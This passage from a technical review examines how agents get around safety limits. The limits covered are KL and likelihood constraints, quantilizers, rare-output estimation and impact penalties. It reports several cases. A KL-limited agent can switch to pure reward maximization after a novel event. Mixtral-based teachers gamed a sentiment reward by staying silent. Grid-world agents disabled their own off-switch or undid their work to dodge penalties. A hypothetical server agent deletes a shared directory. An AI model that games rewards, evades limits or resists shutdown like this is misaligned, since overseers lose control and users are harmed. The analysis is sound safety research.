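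Suppose an agent decides how many gigabytes of logs to keep. Under the base policy, the density is 0.02 per gigabyte at 1 GB and 0.001 per gigabyte at 100 GB, so keeping 1 GB looks 20 times as normal as keeping 100 GB. If designers record the logarithm of the size instead, this multiplies each density by the number of gigabytes. The densities become 0.02 and 0.1, and keeping 100 GB looks five times as normal as keeping 1 GB.

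Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some re-encoding of the data gives every point whatever density one likes. Even if the overall distribution must keep a fixed shape, such as a standard bell curve, a re-encoding in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one. A density threshold therefore relies on the assumption that the chosen encoding suits the task, which designers rarely state or check.

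The argument applies to some likelihood limits more than others. When actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies, a threshold on β̂ depends on how the actions are encoded, and so does a rule that adds λ ln β̂ to the score. Quantilizers and KL penalties avoid this dependence because they compare two distributions over the same actions. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Le Lan and Dinh also recommend such ratios for detecting anomalies, though designers then have to choose a second distribution.

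Shell commands and text are discrete, so they have probabilities instead of densities, and relabeling them does not change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not carry over directly to discrete inputs, but they point out that designers still have to decide which inputs count as the same. Suppose administrators delete temporary files 60% of the time but write the command in a thousand equally common ways. Each version has a probability of 0.06%, so a rule that blocks anything less likely than one in a thousand would block every version of the most common action. If designers counted all the versions as one action, the rule would allow them all. A quantilizer would delete temporary files equally often either way, because the probabilities of the versions still add up to 60%.

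Discrete probabilities can mislead in another way that better estimates would not fix. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand flips is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet the chance of getting all heads is about 10⁻²²², so anyone who saw it would suspect that something was wrong. Similarly, a long plan that repeats one common command may pass a probability threshold that rejects every realistic plan, even if the probabilities are exact.

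Some researchers attribute the house-number result to estimation errors, which better models could reduce. That view assumes that anomalies fall entirely outside the range of normal data. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because adding even slight noise to the images makes the two ranges overlap. Both views could be partly right. The PixelCNN in Nalisnick's experiments chose each pixel value from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next token, so discrete outputs alone do not prevent the problem.

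### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Another line of research tries to estimate how often a given model does something very rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity as

Pr over x ~ D [M(x) = t],

the probability that a model M produces a particular token t when its input x is drawn at random from a distribution D. The model always outputs its top-ranked token, so all the randomness is in the input. This is not the probability that a person would take an action, and an exact answer would not show whether the model matches people. It bears on a different part of the problem, which is measuring how often a learned base policy would do harm when direct sampling is too expensive.

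Wu and Hilton used transformers (the standard type of language model) with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including English words and fragments of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to get reference probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

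Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution g that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change:

Pr[M(x) = t] = E over x ~ g [ (D(x)/g(x)) · 1{M(x) = t} ].

The last factor is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. One method adjusts each input position independently, and the other takes a random walk through possible inputs. Both need to find inputs that make the model output t.

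Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) avoids that search. It records the model's internal activations just before the output on about 65,000 inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, which are accurate if the two parts are independent. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

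The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimate differed from the reference probability. We calculated these factors from the average squared log errors in the paper.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
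| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, but a typical error of a factor of five is still large. The table also makes the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown probability could not do this. Giving QLD more samples improved it only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main problem.

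Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and reference probabilities without this adjustment. They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If s measures how close the model is to producing the target token, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasingly demanding levels, then

Pr(s ≥ L_K) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

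Nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance multiply to a probability of 10⁻⁹, and one-in-ten chances are easy to estimate. The method works with internal activations, as QLD does, and relies on a fitted model of their distribution. Where that model is wrong in the tail, the estimate can be far too low.

The best method depended on how heavily the evaluation penalized underestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Parulekar and Liu use the loss

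∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + δ)^(−α) dt,

where the small constant δ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With a negligible δ, α = 1.5 penalizes a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate equally. At α = 2, after adjusting for the size of p, the underestimate costs about 6.7 and the overestimate about 1.4. The staged method beat QLD at α = 1.5 on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

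Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing a model for catastrophic behavior may prefer a method that overestimates. That makes sense when the number is the probability of harm. For the probabilities in a likelihood limit, overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, so designers would want α below 1.5. At α = 1 the two penalties are swapped, so the penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold overestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold underestimate. QLD's upward bias would count against it in this setting.

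The rarest reference probabilities are uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu find that this noise is small compared with the differences in error between tokens, so it doesn't explain the results, though it blurs comparisons at the far end of the tail. They note that nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for models of modern size.

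### Tests on current large models

A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compares a current large model's learned probabilities with known true ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does estimate how often larger models produce rare outputs, specifically the probability of a severe response to prompts drawn from a defined distribution. It covers ten models with public weights and frontier models available only through an API. The estimates agree closely with direct sampling where both were possible, but the paper does not validate much smaller probabilities.

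*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare completions, with much narrower relative error ranges in the tail than direct sampling. The distributions it measures are far from bell-shaped. Each token depends on the earlier ones, which makes extreme outcomes more common than a bell curve would predict. Designers who used a bell curve to extrapolate from ordinary outputs could therefore badly underestimate the probability of extreme ones.

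Both papers measure a model's own behavior, so even a precise result could be far from what people do. Researchers could repeat LeBrun and colleagues' experiment at a larger scale by training a model on a current model's output. That would show whether larger models and more data reduce errors in the tail, though the source would still be a model and not a person.

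## What a strong optimizer does with a learned likelihood limit

Tests on random samples show how often a density model is wrong, but they can understate the danger from an agent that optimizes against the model. Such an agent gains by finding actions whose probabilities the model overstates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a peer-reviewed conference paper from 2025, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that a KL limit can fail to restrain an agent even if the density model is an ideal learner with an enormous amount of data.

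### Why a small training error is not enough

Let β be human behavior, β̂ the model that imitates it, and π the agent's policy. Training makes KL(β ‖ β̂) small, because this is the amount by which the model's average log loss exceeds the minimum. A KL limit keeps KL(π ‖ β̂) small. For safety, designers want KL(π ‖ β) to be small, but keeping the other two small doesn't ensure this.

A two-line counterexample proves this. Suppose people never choose some option, while the model and the agent both choose it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. Then

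KL(π ‖ β̂) = 0 and KL(β ‖ β̂) = −ln(1 − ε/2) ≤ ε,

but KL(π ‖ β) = ∞.

An infinite value can overstate the danger. If the option is deleting the shared directory and ε/2 is 10⁻⁵, the agent deletes it only once in 100,000 clean-ups on average. The counterexample shows that a guarantee is missing, but it doesn't show what an agent could do as a result.

### The cost of switching to reward maximization

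The paper's main theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, a model that assigns starting weights to many hypotheses about how people act and then shifts weight toward those that predict well. Cohen and colleagues use an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are all possible prediction programs and a program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ). No computer can run it exactly, but it is a standard mathematical model of careful, open-minded prediction.

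Suppose the maintenance agent's model has learned from years of administrators' commands, all from before 2030. For any program h that predicts those commands, there is a slightly longer program h′ that copies h until the clock first reads 2030 and then predicts whatever commands free the most disk space. If the extra instructions take D bits, h′ starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of h. The two programs predict the same commands until 2030, so no earlier data can change that ratio.

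Every program h has such a partner. When 2030 arrives, the partners together hold at least a 2^(−D) share of the total weight. If π* is the reward-maximizing policy, the model's probability for any later sequence of actions a therefore satisfies

β̂(a) ≥ 2^(−D) π*(a).

The agent can then adopt π* at a limited cost:

KL(π* ‖ β̂) = Σₐ π*(a) ln[π*(a)/β̂(a)] ≤ ln 2^D ≈ 0.69 D nats.

This equals D bits. The paper states the bound as D/log 2, which is 1.44 D nats if the logarithm is natural. That bound is true, but about twice as large as the proof requires.

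The number of extra bits is

D = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, E is the new event, and d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The number u tells the search when a policy is good enough. It equals the target reward multiplied by the probability the model gave to the whole history so far, which is usually tiny. This term need not be large, because the target can be adjusted until u is a simple number. If the history has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), it takes roughly 20 bits to specify the exponent and another 7 to set the target to within 1%, plus some overhead.

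The theorem requires only that the event be new and simple to describe. The agent can imitate the model until the event happens, which adds no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL allowance on the switch. The KL divergence needed doesn't depend on how long the agent maximizes reward afterward. Small allowances per action can therefore add up to a large one. At 0.001 nats per command, a million commands provide 1,000 nats, which would allow about 1,440 bits of extra instructions. The paper does not calculate D for any real system, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

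A smaller limit can still allow the agent to switch some of the time. Suppose the model assigns the switch a probability of exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so that switching every time would require 69 nats. Under a limit of 10 nats, the agent could switch with probability about 15%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose among whole plans would switch with probability at most about 10⁻²⁸, which is 100 times the model's probability.

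Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that could permanently get the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that supplies it. If the budget is large enough to allow the switch, an agent that optimizes fully within that budget will expect at least as much reward as the policy in the theorem. This does not establish whether a real training process would find such a policy.

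### Why more data barely raises the cost

More training data helps only because the simple events it contains are no longer new. Once the clock has read 2030, the agent must wait for another new event, which may take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It therefore grows more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data, or even the logarithm of that logarithm.

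Counting commands shows roughly how slow this is. Suppose the event is the arrival of command number 2ⁿ. Describing it takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed overhead. After a trillion commands, n is about 40, so the next such event takes about 5 bits beyond the overhead. After a trillion trillion commands, it takes about 6. Squaring the amount of data therefore adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the description length of the switch.

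The proposition does not guarantee that the next simple event will come soon, and the number of commands could take years to double. But a server also encounters new software versions, new kinds of hardware failure and new record values. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent can move 10% of its probability to deleting the shared directory, whether administrators do this once in a hundred clean-ups or once in a billion. With exact probabilities, the same move produces a KL divergence of about 0.17 nats in the first case and 1.7 nats in the second. The paper proves that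 under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The paper also includes an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

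Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty but had trouble finding a workable weight for it. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They instead built a hard limit into the agent of 10 or 20 nats of total KL per conversation. They trained four agents with the 10-nat limit and three with the 20-nat limit, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

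The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence from the teacher encouraged silence from the student. A friendly reply could earn more but used up tokens, so the agents earned more in total from many empty exchanges.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to another one, so staying silent added very little to the agent's KL divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more rewards. The 10-nat agents could not make that change within their KL limit and were only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

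Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each teacher won.

| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral vs. 10-nat agent | 84.7% vs. 15.3% | 71.0% vs. 29.0% |
| Mixtral vs. 20-nat agent | 88.7% vs. 11.3% | 96.0% vs. 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent vs. 20-nat agent | 82.3% vs. 17.7% | 85.7% vs. 14.3% |

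The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. A larger budget made the teacher worse, and even the smaller budget allowed a clear decline.

Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. Conversations of 512 tokens had the same total KL budget, so the average budget per token was half as large. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

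The paper also argues that the agents were further from human behavior than from Mixtral. If an agent always behaves in some way and its KL divergence from people is at most 10 nats, people must behave that way at least once in e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 conversations. The paper considers it implausible that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly says nothing to a student who is talking to them. The agents' divergence from people would then exceed 10 nats, even though their measured divergence from Mixtral did not.

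The one-in-22,000 figure depends on the agent always behaving this way. If it behaved this way in 90% of conversations, the human rate would have to be below about one in 96,000 to support the same conclusion, and at 50%, below about one in 2 billion. The argument is weaker than it looks because the 10-nat agents were only moderately successful. Nobody measured how often real teachers behave like this.

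### How far the theory applies to real models

The argument behind the theorem has four premises. An imitator gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. An agent can find and amplify those actions. Policies that nearly maximize reward have short descriptions. Imitators are especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior in new situations.

The experiment supports most of this but does not test whether reward-maximizing policies have short descriptions. Silence probably earned close to the maximum reward, but that is not why it is simple. A policy that took control of a company's servers to raise its score would be simple only in the sense that a short program could search for it. For the limit to allow that policy, Mixtral would have to assign non-negligible probability to the results of that search, and the experiment provides no evidence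 that it does.

Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator either. Trained networks may approximately favor short programs, and LeBrun and colleagues' finding that language models spread probability too widely fits the first premise. But a network might also be overconfident in a new situation and give almost no probability to anything unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues answer that if ideally careful prediction has a problem, developers should worry more about that problem as real models become more careful. This supports caution about future systems, but it doesn't show how close current ones are to the ideal.

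Some readers of the paper doubt that imitation is the weak point. They argue that if a situation is familiar enough for an agent to predict what will earn reward, it should also be familiar enough to predict what a normal person would do. One reply is that an agent can often predict reward in situations where it can't predict behavior. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would have gone about it in a completely different way. The reply seems right for the full disk, since an agent can count gigabytes on any server but may have no idea how administrators behave on a new kind of machine.

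Designers could also check how normal the behavior looks at several scales. Mixtral gives an empty turn a high probability after ten other empty turns, but it might give a low probability to a summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout". An exact base policy would make this check unnecessary, because it would already give the whole conversation a low probability. With a learned base policy, the check would help only if the model gave low probabilities to summaries of strange behavior, which designers would have to test.

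A commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* calls staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" than a principled aim. They would prefer to describe more accurately what people care about and then optimize that. If that worked, a limit would be unnecessary, but designers use likelihood limits because they expect the description to have errors.

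The paper's own remedy is a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which nobody yet knows how to build efficiently.

### Large reward errors and an exact base policy

A KL limit can also fail if designers know the base policy exactly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is the error. The result depends on how often very large errors occur under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function, or

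e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

If the observed reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. It follows the base policy almost all the time and very rarely does something with an enormous reward.

Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ for every t above 1. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that gets one of these rewards in every 10,000 attempts, and otherwise follows the base policy, raises its average reward by about 150 with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.003 nats. If the chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising the average by 150 would require a KL divergence of at least about 145 nats.

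If the true value V is not heavy-tailed, the huge rewards come from errors. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the true value approaches that of the base policy, while the observed reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that the optimization is wasted, not that it causes harm.

However, the same mathematics implies that if harm is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from it can have arbitrarily high expected harm. Taylor's bound rules this out for a quantilizer built on an exact base policy, but the quantilizer can still do little better than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among outcomes whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If errors in the observed reward are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier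 tail, the average true value falls back to that of the base policy as the threshold rises.

The outcome is much better when errors are independent of true value and neither is heavy-tailed. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. So whether a KL penalty works can depend on the shape of the error distribution.

To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Reward models are networks that score text by how much people would like it. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search found some high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have added about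 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

This is mild evidence that the errors of these reward models are not heavy-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent of true performance. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true performance eventually falls as a model optimizes a learned reward, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because outputs with high error also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed reward models has worked as well as it has.

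Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce another error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward gives a trading agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. A bound also doesn't solve the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, since their theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1. Designers who use a KL limit therefore have to worry about both errors in the learned base policy and extreme errors in the reward.

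### KL penalties in recent training methods

Cohen and colleagues stated that all leading language models at the time used a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Some published methods for training reasoning models have since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the KL term used in the earlier GRPO method. The paper explains that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is "not necessary." The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from near 0% to 50%, but the paper's breakdown of the gain does not include removing the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting the KL term.

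Other methods, including REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's method, keep a KL penalty, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey's formula for *DAPO* also includes a KL term, apparently by mistake, since the original paper explicitly removes it. Training on human preferences can also include a KL penalty without computing it as a separate term. For example, direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and its ideal solution is the same as that of reward maximization with a KL penalty (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024).

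These published methods may not represent the most capable systems. *DAPO* itself complains that the developers of leading reasoning models concealed important training details.

*DAPO* still limits how quickly the model changes. Its objective stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability is 28% higher than at the start of the current training round. Because the limit is relative to the model's own recent behavior rather than a fixed base policy, increases can compound. If each round raised an action's probability by 28%, an action that started at 10⁻⁵ would become nearly certain after about 47 rounds. *DAPO* raises the limit from the usual 20% to 28% so that improbable tokens can become common more easily and the model explores more.

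*DAPO* relies on a reward that is harder to exploit instead of a KL penalty. The model gets 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so there is no learned reward model whose errors it could amplify. This works well for mathematics problems with known answers. The maintenance agent's reward is also exact, because the operating system reports how many gigabytes each command frees. But that reward is highest when the agent deletes the shared directory.

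## What an impact penalty needs to know about untaken alternatives

An impact penalty can stop the maintenance agent from deleting the shared directory even if nobody knows how often administrators delete it. The penalty depends on two predictions: how the server will run without the directory, and how it would have run under an alternative. If the agent deletes the directory, it can later compare the first prediction with what happened, but it can't do this for the second because it never took the alternative.

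### Measuring a change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states of the world. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if no route exists. With γ = 0.99, a route of ten steps gives about 0.90. If sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

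d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

Deleting a directory that has no backup makes every state containing it unreachable, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving the directory to another disk is small because the agent can move it back. A simpler measure penalizes the agent only if it can no longer return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible step, so an agent that must permanently delete one temporary file would receive no additional penalty for deleting everything else.

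Attainable utility preservation instead compares the Qᵢ, the agent's prospects on each auxiliary goal, with and without the action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where a₀ means doing nothing. Dividing by the total achievable value keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever units the goals use. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner.

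This penalty also applies to gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because doing so preserves its ability to pursue every goal. In both papers, agents did this under some versions of the penalty that counted only losses. But penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

### What each baseline requires and encourages

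The choice of baseline determines which prediction the penalty needs.

| Baseline | Prediction needed for the baseline | Main bad incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | None, because the agent observed it | Preventing changes that others make |
| Inaction since the start | The present state if the agent had never acted | Undoing the benefits of the task |
| Stepwise inaction | What would follow if the agent skipped only its latest action | Leaving delayed harm in place |

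A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts every change against the agent, including changes it didn't cause, so the agent has an incentive to prevent them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a conveyor-belt restaurant takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it. An agent on a server might likewise block a colleague's software update.

Comparing with inaction since the start removes this incentive, because the colleague would have installed the update anyway. But it can create an incentive for the agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counted as impact. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back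 on the belt. Similarly, if the full disk would have stopped the server, the maintenance agent could collect its reward for freeing space and then reduce its penalty by filling the disk again.

The prediction also gets harder over time. After the agent has worked on a server for a month, the world model has to predict what state the server would be in if the agent had left it alone, including what its users would have done during that month.

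Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing from the previous state. The penalty then counts each action once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work, but it also gains nothing by cleaning up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. A maintenance agent that stopped a database to compress its files would likewise have no reason to restart it.

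Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline from the start after all. To prevent offsetting, designers could keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might outweigh later side effects and that it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved, because designers want the agent to restart the database but not to refill the disk, and none of these baselines distinguishes the two cases.

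Using inaction as the baseline can also leave harm unpenalized. On a winding road, a car crashes soon after its driver stops steering. Spilling coffee in the car does no extra harm compared with a crash, so the stepwise penalty doesn't count it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to define an equivalent for every task.

### Simulating long periods of inaction

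If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, a broken vase is part of the stepwise baseline. To charge for the damage, the penalty has to look ahead when the agent acts. It does this with inaction rollouts, which are simulations of the agent doing nothing, one starting after its action and one starting from the baseline state. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts through the average

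RV(sₜ) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ),

where V is a measure of value, such as the reachability of some state, and sₜ₊ₖ is the state after k steps of inaction.

Without rollouts, the penalty can be far too small. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. A one-step comparison assumes that after doing nothing once, the agent would pursue this goal and disable the switch on the next step. Disabling the switch now therefore appears to gain only 1 unit, whereas the gain over being switched off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 units at the paper's γ of 0.996. In the experiments, the agent without rollouts disabled the switch. The agent with nine-step rollouts passed all five tests, but it had a perfect model of its world.

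Outside a grid world, the model has to learn what inaction does, and a working agent is rarely inactive. If an agent does nothing on a random 5% of its steps, the chance that any given step begins a run of nine idle steps is about two in a trillion. A server's monitoring logs would help because they cover long quiet periods, but they contain little data on quiet periods after someone has deleted a shared directory. The rollout also has to be long enough, since a one-day simulation would usually find no harm if a program reads that directory once a month.

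The 2018 paper avoided the learning problem by using a perfect model of inaction. For the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the effects of inaction from the agent's experience. Where the agent had never tried doing nothing, they assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well as an exact model in their small worlds. In a busier world, the penalty could then count other people's changes as the agent's impact, which would bring back the incentive to interfere.

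### How prediction errors enter the penalty

The penalty depends on the difference between two predictions. Let V(a) be the true average value after action a, and let e(a) be the model's error. The predicted difference is

V̂(a) − V̂(a₀) = [V(a) − V(a₀)] + [e(a) − e(a₀)].

If both predictions have the same error, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose billing fails in 10% of months if the agent does nothing and in 30% if it deletes the old logs. A model that predicts 15% and 35% is wrong about both but gets the difference of 20 percentage points right. A model that predicts 10% for both is right about doing nothing, but it results in a penalty of zero for deleting the logs.

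Errors specific to an unusual action don't cancel, and they are likely to be the largest errors because the training data contain few examples of that action. A world model's overall accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the penalty. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on predicting physical systems from images, reports that in a simulated block-pushing task, the model with the lower overall prediction error was less accurate at predicting the difference between two actions.

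Random errors can make the agent too cautious. If the two predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, a harmless action gets an average penalty of about 1.13σ per auxiliary goal, before weighting. The penalty uses absolute values, so errors on different goals add up instead of canceling.

Learned predictions weakened the penalty even in simple settings. In the 2020 future-task experiments, an agent with exactly computed values caused no side effects in the three worlds where exact computation was feasible. When the agent used a neural network's estimates instead, it caused an average of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode. Agents without a penalty caused 1, 1 and 2, so the approximate penalty still prevented most side effects.

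*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a learned penalty in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers also scored how much it disturbed green cells, but hid that score from the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the game, kept the green cells out of the reward because designers usually can't list every side effect. The penalty used only one auxiliary goal, taken from a network that had learned to compress images of the game.

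On the four tasks, the agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as many side effects as the same learning method without the penalty. It earned at least as much reward on three of the tasks and less on the other. These are good results for a penalty that had no information about green cells, though the researchers tested the agents in the same worlds used for training. Side effects tended to increase as training covered more worlds. They also increased with more complex auxiliary goals, which were harder for the network to learn.

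Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli prove that a standard learning method eventually finds the correct penalty in a finite world. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which on a real server would mean deleting the shared directory many times.

### When the model misses a harmful outcome

In a version of option C with simpler numbers, deleting the shared directory gains the agent 1 unit of reward and has a 0.2 probability of causing 10 units of harm. The world model estimates that probability as 0.001, and the penalty's weight λ is 5.

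| | True probability | Modeled probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of harm | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Penalty (5 × chance × 10) | 10 | 0.05 |
| Gain minus penalty | −9 | 0.95 |

The agent deletes the directory, although it should not, given the true probability. The break-even probability is 1/(5 × 10) = 0.02, so the penalty prevents the deletion as long as the model underestimates the risk by less than a factor of ten.

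Designers could raise λ, but with this model it would have to exceed 100 to stop the deletion. At that weight, a predicted impact of just over 0.01 units, which could easily be a random error, would block a harmless job worth 1 unit. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight during use to control the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so designers don't have to guess λ in advance. However, a limit on the long-run rate still allows some bad outcomes.

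If the model leaves out a harmful outcome, the penalty for it is zero however heavily it is weighted. This can happen without a statistical error. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that designers usually include the details relevant to the task and ignore the rest. Its example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model contains nothing about the rug's condition. A reachability penalty has the same problem, because if clean and dirty rugs are the same state in the model, dirtying the rug makes no state harder to reach.

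The paper's remedy is to change the environment instead of the model. For example, server administrators could make shared directories read-only. This protects the directories even if the agent's model fails to predict the danger, but someone has to know which directories to protect.

### Average effects and individual cases

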